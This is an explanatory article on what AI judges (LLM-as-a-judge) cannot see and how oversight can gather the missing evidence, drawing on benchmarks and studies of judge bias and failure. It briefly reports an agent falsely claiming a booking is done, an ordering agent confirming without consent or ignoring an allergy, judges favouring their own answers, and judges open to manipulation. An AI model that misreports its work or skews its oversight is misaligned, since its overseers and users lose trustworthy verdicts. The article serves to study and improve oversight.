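# What AI judges cannot see, and how oversight can gather the missing evidence

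## What does an AI judge see, and what lies outside its view?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads another AI system's output, along with any context its operators supply, and returns a score, a ranking or a list of faults. The output may be a chatbot's reply, a summary, a piece of code or the record of a long task. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use the judgments to compare models, to filter training data, and as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well. A judge's recurring mistakes can therefore distort the rankings of current models and shape later ones.

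*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI judges have taken over much of this work from two older methods. Human graders set the standard for quality, but they were slow and expensive and often disagreed. Automatic metrics, such as those that count the words a machine translation shares with a reference translation, were quick but worked only when someone could define the target in advance. A language model can follow written grading instructions on open-ended text, and its operators can run it as many times as they are willing to pay for.

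The price difference is large. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, one judge model graded 2,304 reports for about $629, or 27 cents each. Ten PhD-level annotators covered twelve reports. Each of the twelve came with roughly 300 rubric items, and every item needed two independent labels, so even this small sample took more than 7,000 human labels. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares the cost of checking one model-written rationale: about $0.60 for people and $0.017 for an AI judge, which needs two seconds. (The human figure is an estimate that assumes three people spending a minute each at $12 an hour.)

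Expert judgment takes far more time and money than automated grading. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments of legal work from practising lawyers and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade a single comparison. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other, so it is tempting to use the cheaper option.

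Some products generate too much text for people to check by hand. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check hundreds of thousands of short texts a week, each explaining to viewers why the service recommends a title. The whole pipeline costs a few thousand dollars a week to run.

### What a verdict depends on

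You and colleagues write the basic case as a formula:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under review, C is the context the operators supply with it, J is the judge and ŷ is the verdict. J includes everything the model learned in training, so the judge can apply general knowledge to a case. J may also include some randomness, since the same judge can grade a borderline answer differently on two runs. But facts about the particular case can affect the verdict only through x and C.

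If two situations produce the same x and the same C, the judge has no basis for treating them differently, even if one deserves a pass and the other a fail. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness may suit one reader but be unacceptable for another with a health condition. Unless the question or the context mentions the reader's health, the judge sees the same material for both readers, and a single verdict will be wrong for one of them. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators plausible details about the user, some pairs of models swapped places in the rankings.

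The same limit applies to people who grade from a fixed set of materials. The GDPval experts saw a request, some reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They drew on years of professional experience, but they did not watch a client use the work. High agreement between an AI judge and such graders is therefore weak evidence about anything that neither saw.

### One evaluation call

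Whoever builds the test decides what goes into C. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation software, Inspect, describes a fairly typical default. The software fills a template with the question that the tester put to the model, the model's answer, a grading criterion from the dataset and some instructions. The criterion might be that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. Markers with a random code separate these fields, so that text inside an answer cannot easily be mistaken for part of the template. The grading model then reasons in writing and ends with a letter, C for correct or I for incorrect, and the software extracts the last grade it finds. The template leaves out earlier turns of the conversation unless the tester chooses to include them. If the dataset contains no criterion, that field is blank.

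According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a reference answer. Judges that check summaries or search-based answers usually see the source text too. Standard judge templates have no place for the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model), the company's policy, or the tools that the model called. They also contain nothing about why the user asked, beyond what the user typed, or about what happened in the hour after the answer.

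### Unsupplied evidence, inaccessible evidence and lack of skill

Unsupplied evidence is relevant material that exists in recorded form but that nobody gave to the judge. A system prompt left out of the judge's template is an example, since someone could have pasted it in. Inaccessible evidence consists of relevant facts that nobody could give the judge a record of at the time of judging. What happens to the user in the next hour is inaccessible because it has not happened yet.

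Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which a judge was not given the evidence it needed. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Human annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source, because one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and when Kumar and colleagues showed it alone to a judge in three separate runs, the judge found nothing wrong. The same judge flagged the error when it was also given the three passages.

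The problem also arises when an AI system takes actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a flight-booking agent can end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the transcript sees the agent's claim and cannot tell whether it is true. Testers can query the database, and some newer judges fetch such evidence themselves.

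A judge that has the evidence can still get the case wrong through lack of skill, such as weak reasoning or a bias towards longer answers. Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges on claims paired with their source documents, and the judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.775 to 0.795. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone; 0.5 is chance.) Debatable human labels may explain some of that shortfall, but missing documents cannot.

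We can tell these apart by giving the judge the missing record and running it again. If the verdict is now correct, the problem was that the evidence had not been supplied. If the judge is still wrong when a competent person could reach the right answer from the same material, it lacks skill. If nobody can find a record to supply, a better template will not help.

### Three kinds of inaccessible evidence

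Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to tell his mother that he will not be home for the New Year holiday. The chatbot advises him to open with thanks, state the decision plainly and suggest another date. It then drafts a message that does this. He changes a few words and sends it.

The transcript contains the user's request, the advice and the draft. A judge can tell from these whether the draft is polite and whether the advice answers the question. The user may also have mentioned that his mother had just left hospital, in an earlier conversation that the service stored. If the judge was not given that conversation, it is unsupplied evidence. No record exists of the other facts that matter here.

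**Tacit context** covers the purposes, conventions and local knowledge that people rely on without writing them down. In this family, serious news comes by telephone, so a written message of any kind looks like avoidance. The son did not type this because he has never had to put it into words. Professional standards can also be tacit. Yang and colleagues warn that rubrics may miss features of good legal work that experienced evaluators recognise but find hard to list. A judge given such a rubric is not told about the features the experts could not list.

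**Embodied reception** is how a person with senses and a body experiences an output, including how it sounds, tastes or feels to the touch, and whether it seems funny or disturbing. Whether the mother finds the message warm or cold depends only partly on its wording. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports experiments with messages of apology and blame, some of them labelled as written with AI help. Participants took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The scenarios were hypothetical, so people might react differently to a message from their own son. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader doubted the sincerity of any apology letter written with AI, "even just a little".

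Other people react in the opposite way. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people who had asked AI for advice on how to communicate with others, mostly in close relationships. One woman was moved almost to tears when she discovered that her mother was asking AI how to talk to her. Most interviewees thought that such use showed effort, while a few found it insincere or "perfunctory". The interviews are a poor guide to how common each reaction is, because all the interviewees used AI themselves and were aged 19 to 30, and Wan and Hwang did not interview the people they were communicating with. Still, it seems unlikely that a judge could tell from the mother's draft how her daughter would react.

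**Live reactions** are what real users say, do or feel during or after using a system, along with the outcomes that follow. The man may feel relieved or uneasy as he presses send. His mother may call at once, or she may write back that it is no problem when she is in fact hurt, and a judge that saw her reply would be misled. By spring they may be closer or barely speaking. About half of Wan and Hwang's interviewees thought that AI advice had made little or no difference to their relationships. A few suspected that the AI's tendency to avoid conflict could conceal deeper problems, and advice that did this would look good in a transcript.

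Companies encounter the same gap with far larger numbers of people. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* explains that a judge can check whether an output meets a quality standard, but finding out whether users are better off takes an experiment on real users. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of their experiments to prevent harm such as shorter sessions, more frequent crashes or lower retention, and no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. The figure overstates what judges miss, because a judge of text wouldn't be expected to predict crashes. Netflix also treated a pass from its judges as necessary but not sufficient. Kong and colleagues compared showing members the judged explanations with showing them none, over five weeks and tens of millions of members, and found that the explanations led to a 0.3% relative rise in sessions in which a member found something to play.

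AI laboratories sometimes acknowledge this limit in their own safety tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic classed a test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to be informative, and its targets were simulated rather than human.

### How the boundary moves

Which evidence an AI judge can access depends on what records exist when it judges. If the man's sister asks their mother how she took the message and writes down the answer, the next judge can read it. A recording of the phone call, a sensor reading, or a survey a month later would also provide evidence that the first judge lacked.

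*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives an idea of how long it takes to record how evaluators reach their judgments. Its 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets while software logged their actions in the interface, and they afterwards explained their reasoning aloud. Each item took just under a minute to judge, and the logging added no time. The spoken explanations added about five minutes per item, for a total of around six. A model can then use these records to try to reproduce each evaluator's judgments.

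Such a record is still partial. People who explain a choice afterwards may leave out or tidy up their real reasons, and a recording of the mother's voice doesn't fully show what she felt. A follow-up in the spring can help an AI judge assess later advice better, but it comes too late for the message the man has already sent.

### Unprimed reviewers and routing

People have to collect this evidence, and what they know beforehand affects what they notice. An unprimed reviewer examines an output without being told what fault to look for or what other evaluators concluded. The DRBench Pro annotators were only partly unprimed. They could not see one another's labels or the AI judges' verdicts, but they worked from a rubric, which directed their attention to faults its writers had already thought of. This setup is reasonable for testing whether a judge applies a rubric correctly, but much less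 suitable for finding out what the rubric omits.

People can review only a tiny share of what AI systems produce, so someone also has to choose which cases they see. Routing means deciding which cases go to which evaluator and making sure the findings reach the person or rule that decides. Netflix does this by drawing about 300 explanations each week during its tests. The sample includes explanations that the judges passed at once, passed after revision and rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three trained raters review each explanation. If a judge's agreement with the majority falls too far below the average rater's, the system raises an alert and the company re-tunes the judge.

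That alert never went off during the five-week experiment, but the raters kept finding faults that did not show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges use, so that the judges check for it in future.

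## Can a more capable judge make up for evidence it was not given?

A more capable judge makes better use of the material it receives, but there is a limit to how much this can help. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, defines that limit exactly.

Let W stand for the facts that decide whether an output is acceptable, such as the contents of a source document. E is everything the judge receives, which means the output x and the context C from the earlier formula, and V is the verdict. The mutual information I(W;E) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing E reduces our uncertainty about W. It is zero if E reveals nothing about W. If W can influence V only through E, then

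I(W;V) ≤ I(W;E)

This is the data-processing inequality: the verdict cannot carry more information about the facts than the judge's input does.

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that E and V jointly carry about W:

I(W;E) + I(W;V|E) = I(W;V) + I(W;E|V)

The term I(W;V|E) is what V adds about W for someone who already knows E. It is zero because the judge worked out V from E, perhaps with some random choices unrelated to W. The last term, I(W;E|V), cannot be negative, so I(W;V) is at most I(W;E). This limit holds however skilled the judge is. Skill affects how much of E's information about W the verdict keeps, but it cannot add to that information.

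### A worked example

Suppose an AI system writes 100 answers from source documents, and 20 of them contradict their sources, but nothing in the text of those 20 distinguishes them from the sound ones. A judge that reads only the answers makes 20 errors if it passes them all and 80 if it flags them all. If it flags each answer with probability p, it will on average miss 20(1 − p) faulty answers and wrongly flag 80p sound ones, for a total of 20 + 60p errors, which is lowest when p = 0. A judge that guesses might make fewer than 20 errors on a single run by chance, but no judge restricted to the answers can expect to, whereas a skilled judge that also had the sources could make none.

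The judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. Every other strategy here also has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

It matters that the answers look alike. Suppose instead that 20 of the answers are oddly vague, and that 15 of those and 5 of the other 80 are faulty. A judge that flags the vague answers makes only 10 errors, because it wrongly flags 5 sound answers and misses 5 faulty ones. The text now contains some evidence about the sources, which a good judge may notice when a poor one would not. We have to measure how much evidence a given set of outputs contains, because it can't be worked out from the inequality.

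*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to the first version of the example. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair produces a task that looks finished but is wrong. In one item, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The judge was Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Without the instruction, it passed 246 of the 251 correct recordings and all 273 of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 49%. With the instruction, it scored 77.6% on the benchmark's harder items and 96% on its easier ones.

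### What the judge already knows

The inequality assumes that W affects the verdict only through E. But a judge also has knowledge from its training, K, which may be related to W. The limit then becomes I(W;E,K), which can be higher. If ten of the 20 faulty answers make claims that any well-read person would recognise as false, a judge with that general knowledge can catch them without the sources. More capable models usually know more, so this is one way capability can make up for missing evidence.

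A judge's own knowledge best makes up for missing evidence when the facts are public and stable. In the case of the second-floor addition, a judge might well know what building work costs. But the AI system had said only that its three passages did not give the cost, and a judge can't work out from building prices what those passages contained. A company's refund policy or a user's earlier instructions are equally hard to guess.

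Prior knowledge can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues removed the user's question from a judge that already lacked the source, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, though they had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The question may have led the judge to form its own answer and reject any that differed. This explanation is uncertain because the prompts in the two conditions also differed in wording.

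### The same judges with and without the source

The main experiments by Kumar and colleagues measure how well judges do with only the output and their own knowledge. The experiments used seven public datasets covering question answering, summarisation, translation, instruction following, claim checking and arithmetic. In the basic comparison, each model judged the same outputs twice with the same prompt, once with the relevant source material and once without. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest.

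One test used 300 answers in which human annotators had marked any errors. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors a judge finds with the share of its complaints that are correct. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. The best score with the source was 0.476. The judges without the source flagged 73–80% of the text even in answers with no errors.

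The second test used 1,100 claims and their source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.775–0.795 with the documents and 0.565–0.587 without them. Providing the documents raised accuracy by about 0.2, while the best and worst judges differed by only 0.022 without them. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish a ceiling on accuracy without the documents. They tested three models, two from the same tier, and a model with wider knowledge might guess better.

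A judge that lacks the source may flag correct content, miss errors, or do both. On news summaries, the judge without the article found 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the faulty ones.

If missing evidence is the cause, the source should help most with errors that the output alone cannot reveal. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Supplying the source raised the detection rate by an average of 21 points where the evidence lay entirely outside the output, and lowered it by 10 points where the evidence lay entirely within it. The pattern is fragile because it depends partly on two sets of translations out of English, where the source made the judge worse. The judge must also be able to use the source. On one set of long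 documents, supplying it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

The judge also needs the right evidence. Its false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 when it received the source for a different answer, but fell to 7.5 with the correct source. Adding a human-written reference summary to the news article erased 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because the judge objected to correct sentences that the summary didn't cover. Giving the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall it had with the whole source.

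### When a system acts on the verdict

Developers often send a judge's comments back to the system so that it can revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to requests with constraints that a program could check, such as length, format and keywords. The "blind" judge saw only the response. After the system revised its work using that judge's feedback, the share of constraints it met fell from 84% to 70%. A system told to revise without any feedback reached 87%.

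| Share correct after one round | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No feedback, told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the same judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Feedback from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the system fixed 90 unmet constraints with the blind judge's feedback, about as many as without it. But it also broke 331 constraints that it had previously met, compared with 56 without feedback. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the results got worse with each round.

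This judge was missing more than most deployed judges are, since it couldn't see the request. In a follow-up, the judge saw the request with the constraints removed, as if a company had put them in a system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The other two tasks give weaker support. On question answering, the blind judge's feedback was about as harmful as a bare instruction to revise, and on arithmetic the bare instruction was much worse. Feedback from a judge that lacks the evidence can therefore be worse than no feedback, but this clearly happened on only one of the three tasks.

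We are cautious about the study as a whole, partly because Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak all work for Hosho, a company in this area. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs, counting each part separately, and tested 81. Only 32 of the 81 met the bar they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they wrote them. One headline result also depends on how they matched complaints to errors. Access to the source increased the share of errors found by 26 points under a generous matching method but reduced it by 3 under a strict one. The F1 and balanced-accuracy results above don't depend on that choice. We put more weight on the broad contrast between judges with and without the source than on the exact size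 of any effect.

### Judges that fetch their own evidence

The data-processing inequality limits a judge to the information in E and its own knowledge, but E doesn't have to be fixed in advance. A judge with tools can run the code, search the web, query a database or open a log before it decides. This is the strongest reply to the argument so far, and it has a growing literature. You and colleagues call such a system "Agent-as-a-Judge" and describe it as a loop:

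aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

The judge starts in a state s₀ that contains the output and any initial context. At each step t, its policy π picks an action aₜ, such as a database query. The tool or environment Ω returns an observation oₜ, and the update rule u adds it to the state. After T steps, g turns the accumulated findings into a verdict. In the flight-booking case, the judge might look for the reservation, find none, check whether it is searching under the right name, and fail the agent.

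The inequality still applies, with E now including everything the judge has gathered. But the amount of evidence in E depends partly on the judge's skill, since a better judge knows where to look and when to keep looking. Capability can therefore make up for evidence the judge was not given, provided the judge can access the place where it is stored.

Judges that use tools gather evidence in different ways. You et al. classified the tools in 34 such judges and found that code execution and search were the most common. Some judges follow fixed rules, such as sending every mathematical claim to a solver. Others search only when the evidence they have seems weak, or choose each check based on the previous result. The most active ones run new tests, for example by clicking through an application to see whether it works.

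### What the tools add

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models, with and without tools, as judges of 516 records of AI agents searching the web, editing files and databases, or using office software. For everything except the web searches, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect a live copy of the result. Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 (out of 100) and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks and less than 2 on one type of database task.

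Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 on these records without tools, while GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with tools at low reasoning effort. Presumably the records already held much of the evidence, and a stronger model could extract more of it. Extra reasoning helped less reliably. When Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort to medium, its score with tools rose to 76.0, but at high effort it fell back to 73.8.

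Code review shows a similar benefit. Early automated reviewers usually saw only the lines that a programmer had changed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. But the reviewer's skill still matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that, when given the necessary repositories, Opus 4.7 found a bug in Claude Code that Opus 4.6 missed.

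Other results are more mixed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that checking tools helped most with advanced coding and also helped with long factual answers, but gave uneven results on advanced mathematics. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges that assess AI research agents, and the best judge reached only 47.5% accuracy at detecting faults that the researchers had introduced into reports. Judges had more trouble with unsupported claims than with badly formed tool calls.

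Tools can make a judge worse. In *AgentHorizon*, judges either received a whole recording at once or used tools to look through its screenshots and action log. With tools, balanced accuracy on the harder items rose from 68.6% to 80.9% for GPT-5.5, fell from 77.6% to 70.4% for Qwen 3.6 27B, and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lù and colleagues point out that the two set-ups differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the changes to any single feature. The tools added no facts about the case beyond those in the recordings, so the comparison mainly tests how well judges handle evidence they already have.

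You et al. likewise found that agent judges did not consistently outperform conventional ones on standard benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where a judge picks the correct answer from a pair, the best agent judge scored 66.7% and the best conventional one 67.7%. Such benchmarks supply a fixed pair of answers and barely test whether a judge can find missing evidence, so we can infer little from them about cases where a decisive record is in a database.

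Gathering evidence also costs money and carries risks. In *AgentHorizon*, the GPT-5.5 judge cost about 40 cents per recording and Claude Opus 4.7 about 66 cents. At each extra step, the judge may search for the wrong thing or misread a result. A web page or file may contain text designed to manipulate the judge, and a judge that can act on a live system might alter what it is supposed to inspect.

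### Evidence that tools cannot fetch

An agent judge can find existing records, and it can also run tests to gather some evidence that nobody has recorded. For example, if nobody has checked whether a program crashes on an empty file, the judge can run the program on one. This works when the judge can reproduce the relevant event, as it often can with software.

For the many events that can't be reproduced, the judge depends on what someone recorded at the time. The items in *AgentHorizon* contain screenshots and action logs but not the full state of each application. If a setting changed without appearing in the screenshots or logs, a judge that later examines the recording can't discover the change.

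The tests that show gains from tools also concentrate on questions that a judge can settle from a record. For the office tasks in *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues removed instructions with subjective elements and kept only tasks whose completion they could verify from visible changes on the computer. They also dropped database and file tasks with ambiguous descriptions. These choices are sensible because a benchmark needs reliable labels. But the resulting gain of about 13 points comes from checks such as whether a slide has the requested title, and doesn't measure how well a judge can tell whether the presentation suits its audience.

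People's intentions are often missing from the record too. Trębacz and colleagues note that checks used in training can draw on extra information about the task, whereas a deployed code reviewer often has to work with incomplete specifications and changing conventions. It must avoid assuming too much about what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer deletes a slow validation step from a script. She may plan to run the script once and throw it away, or she may have forgotten that a colleague relies on the step. The repository looks the same in both cases, so even a reviewer with every tool available is in the same position as the judge with the 100 identical answers. Asking her might well be the best option, but the new evidence would then come from a person.

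The same difficulty arises with the man who messaged his mother about the New Year holiday. With permission, an agent judge could search his stored conversations, but it could not look up his family's unwritten rules or his mother's reaction. It could guess from what it has learned about other families, and a more capable judge would probably guess better. The guess might be good enough for most mothers. If this mother is unusual in a way that nobody has written down, the judge cannot tell. Evaluators would have to test whether her son or anyone else could.

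## Which known blind spots of AI judges come from missing evidence?

An AI judge can miss a fault because it lacks evidence, but many of its documented failures have other causes. Irrelevant features, such as which answer comes first, can sway a judge that has all the evidence it needs. A judge may also lack the subject knowledge to recognise a fault in the material it was given, or it may describe the fault in a note that nobody reads. Each cause needs its own remedy, and giving the judge more documents reliably helps only when the cause is missing evidence.

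| Cause | Does a better model help? | Does a better rubric help? | Does better access to evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reading | With answer order, mostly; with self-preference, not so far | Little effect on self-preference | No, and extra context can add bias |
| Lack of skill | Often | Yes, if it points to specific faults | Not by itself |
| Faults noticed but not passed on | No | Only if something acts on the scores | No |
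| Evidence never received | Only if general knowledge fills the gap | No | Yes, if a record exists |

### Biased reading

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because it comes first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that swapping the order changed 25–50% of verdicts in earlier studies. In the paper's own tests, run in March and April 2026, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on ordinary chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set. On a scale of position bias from 0 (none) to 0.5 (the same position always wins), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 0.192. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed Qwen 3 8B's bias, because the model gave almost identical verdicts each time.

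Position bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only slightly biased in that test. But when it compared pairs of news summaries in both orders for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judges called identical answers a tie in either order, and order affected their verdicts only when one answer displayed something like citations.

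The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This cancels the bias but discards information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed and so became ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the same remedy lowered accuracy on deliberately tricky pairs by 3 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts.

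The evidence that AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used a single grading prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found in a medical test that doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Completeness was one of the criteria, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges with human graders. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than the human graders did, and Phi-4-mini by 2 points less.

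Ansari and colleagues also measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

D = r̄ − r

Here r is the rank given by the model that wrote the answer, and r̄ is the average rank given by the other seven models. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't get a high D just by writing good answers. The average D was positive for all eight models, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an overall mean of 1.22.

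Removing the rubric left the effect about the same, and naming each answer's author weakened it only slightly, so hiding names does little to prevent it. Physicians had not finished their review, so we don't yet know whether the authors or the outside judges ranked the answers more accurately.

Judges may favour text that is familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues found that a model's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token. Accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity causes the effect. A panel of judges from several families should dilute the preference.

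Other agents' opinions can sway a judge too. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without the views of six simulated peers. On one benchmark, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all the peers were right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four of the other five judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite. Operators can limit this influence by having the judge rate the answer before it sees other agents' views, then checking whether those views change its rating.

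### Lack of skill

COBOL is an old programming language that many business systems still use, and models have seen relatively little of it in training. IBM uses AI judges to check COBOL code that other models write. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) tested four of these judges on 100 programs containing deliberate faults, and the judges found roughly 45–53% of the faults. They had particular trouble with omissions, such as a missing check that a file operation had worked. The program contained the evidence needed to spot an omission, but the judges had to know what should have been there.

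The researchers then wrote a rule-based checker for more than 30 kinds of fault and added its findings to the judge's prompt. The share of faults the judges found rose to 63–94%. These figures overstate the judges' ability, because the total included only faults that the checker or the unaided judge had found, and the prompt now listed many of them. The checker's findings also seem to have narrowed the judges' attention. Judges given these findings reported only 45–70% of the faults they had reported without them.

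Even an AI judge with the correct answer can grade badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment and need 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official committee gave the models 37, 30 and 8. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave the same answers 88, 90 and 85.

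The scores differed most on the use of legal provisions, where GPT-4o gave each paper 28 points out of 30 and the committee gave each one 0. The papers misapplied the law and sometimes cited articles that do not exist, and the committee would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors. Its members admitted that the papers had looked legally valid at first glance. We can infer little about current judges from the size of the gap, because there were only three papers and the grader dates from 2024.

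Newer models are better at this kind of judging. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that experts agreed with AI judges on only 68% of comparisons in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Norman and colleagues later tested judges on the answer pairs in JudgeBench, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.31, GPT-5.4 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.88.

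Explicit marking rules help as well. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays, using the official regulation and a model answer. On the ten essays where the regulation settled how to mark, three leading AI judges were as consistent with one another as the examiners were. The other five raised the question of how to mark a correct conclusion that omits a decisive statute, which the regulation doesn't address. Two examiners were lenient and one was strict. Most of the models graded like the lenient pair, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading.

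### Faults noticed but not passed on

The main case is an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's built-in AI judge with exhaustive human review of the transcripts and tool calls. The agent was deployed, but the conversations came from generated test scenarios, with five to nine customer turns each.

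The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate gave the overall verdict. In one batch, human review found nine recurring fault patterns, of which the automated system had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 faults and the gate caught none. The numbering shows that the larger batch includes the smaller one, so the two results are not independent. A later review of 160 conversations confirmed 85 more issues, including some faults that had returned after the developers fixed them.

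The judge left notes about possible bugs on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with order confirmation, such as placing an order without a clear yes from the customer. The rubric had no category for such faults, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The release gate did not use the notes or the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and all 220 conversations passed.

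In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming. The failure to check was also filed under brand voice, although the agent's tone was not the problem. Across all the batches, half of the 30 confirmed fault patterns involved things the rubric did not cover: keeping track of the order, guardrails, recovery from errors, and safety.

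Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually noticed the faults and that the rubric and the gate then lost them. The evidence about the gate is strong. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, each because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge left a note.

The accuracy of the notes is less clear. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by keyword and did not report checking each one against a human verdict. Two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found faults in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge left notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two samples are comparable, many of the notes were probably false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would have blocked many sound conversations.

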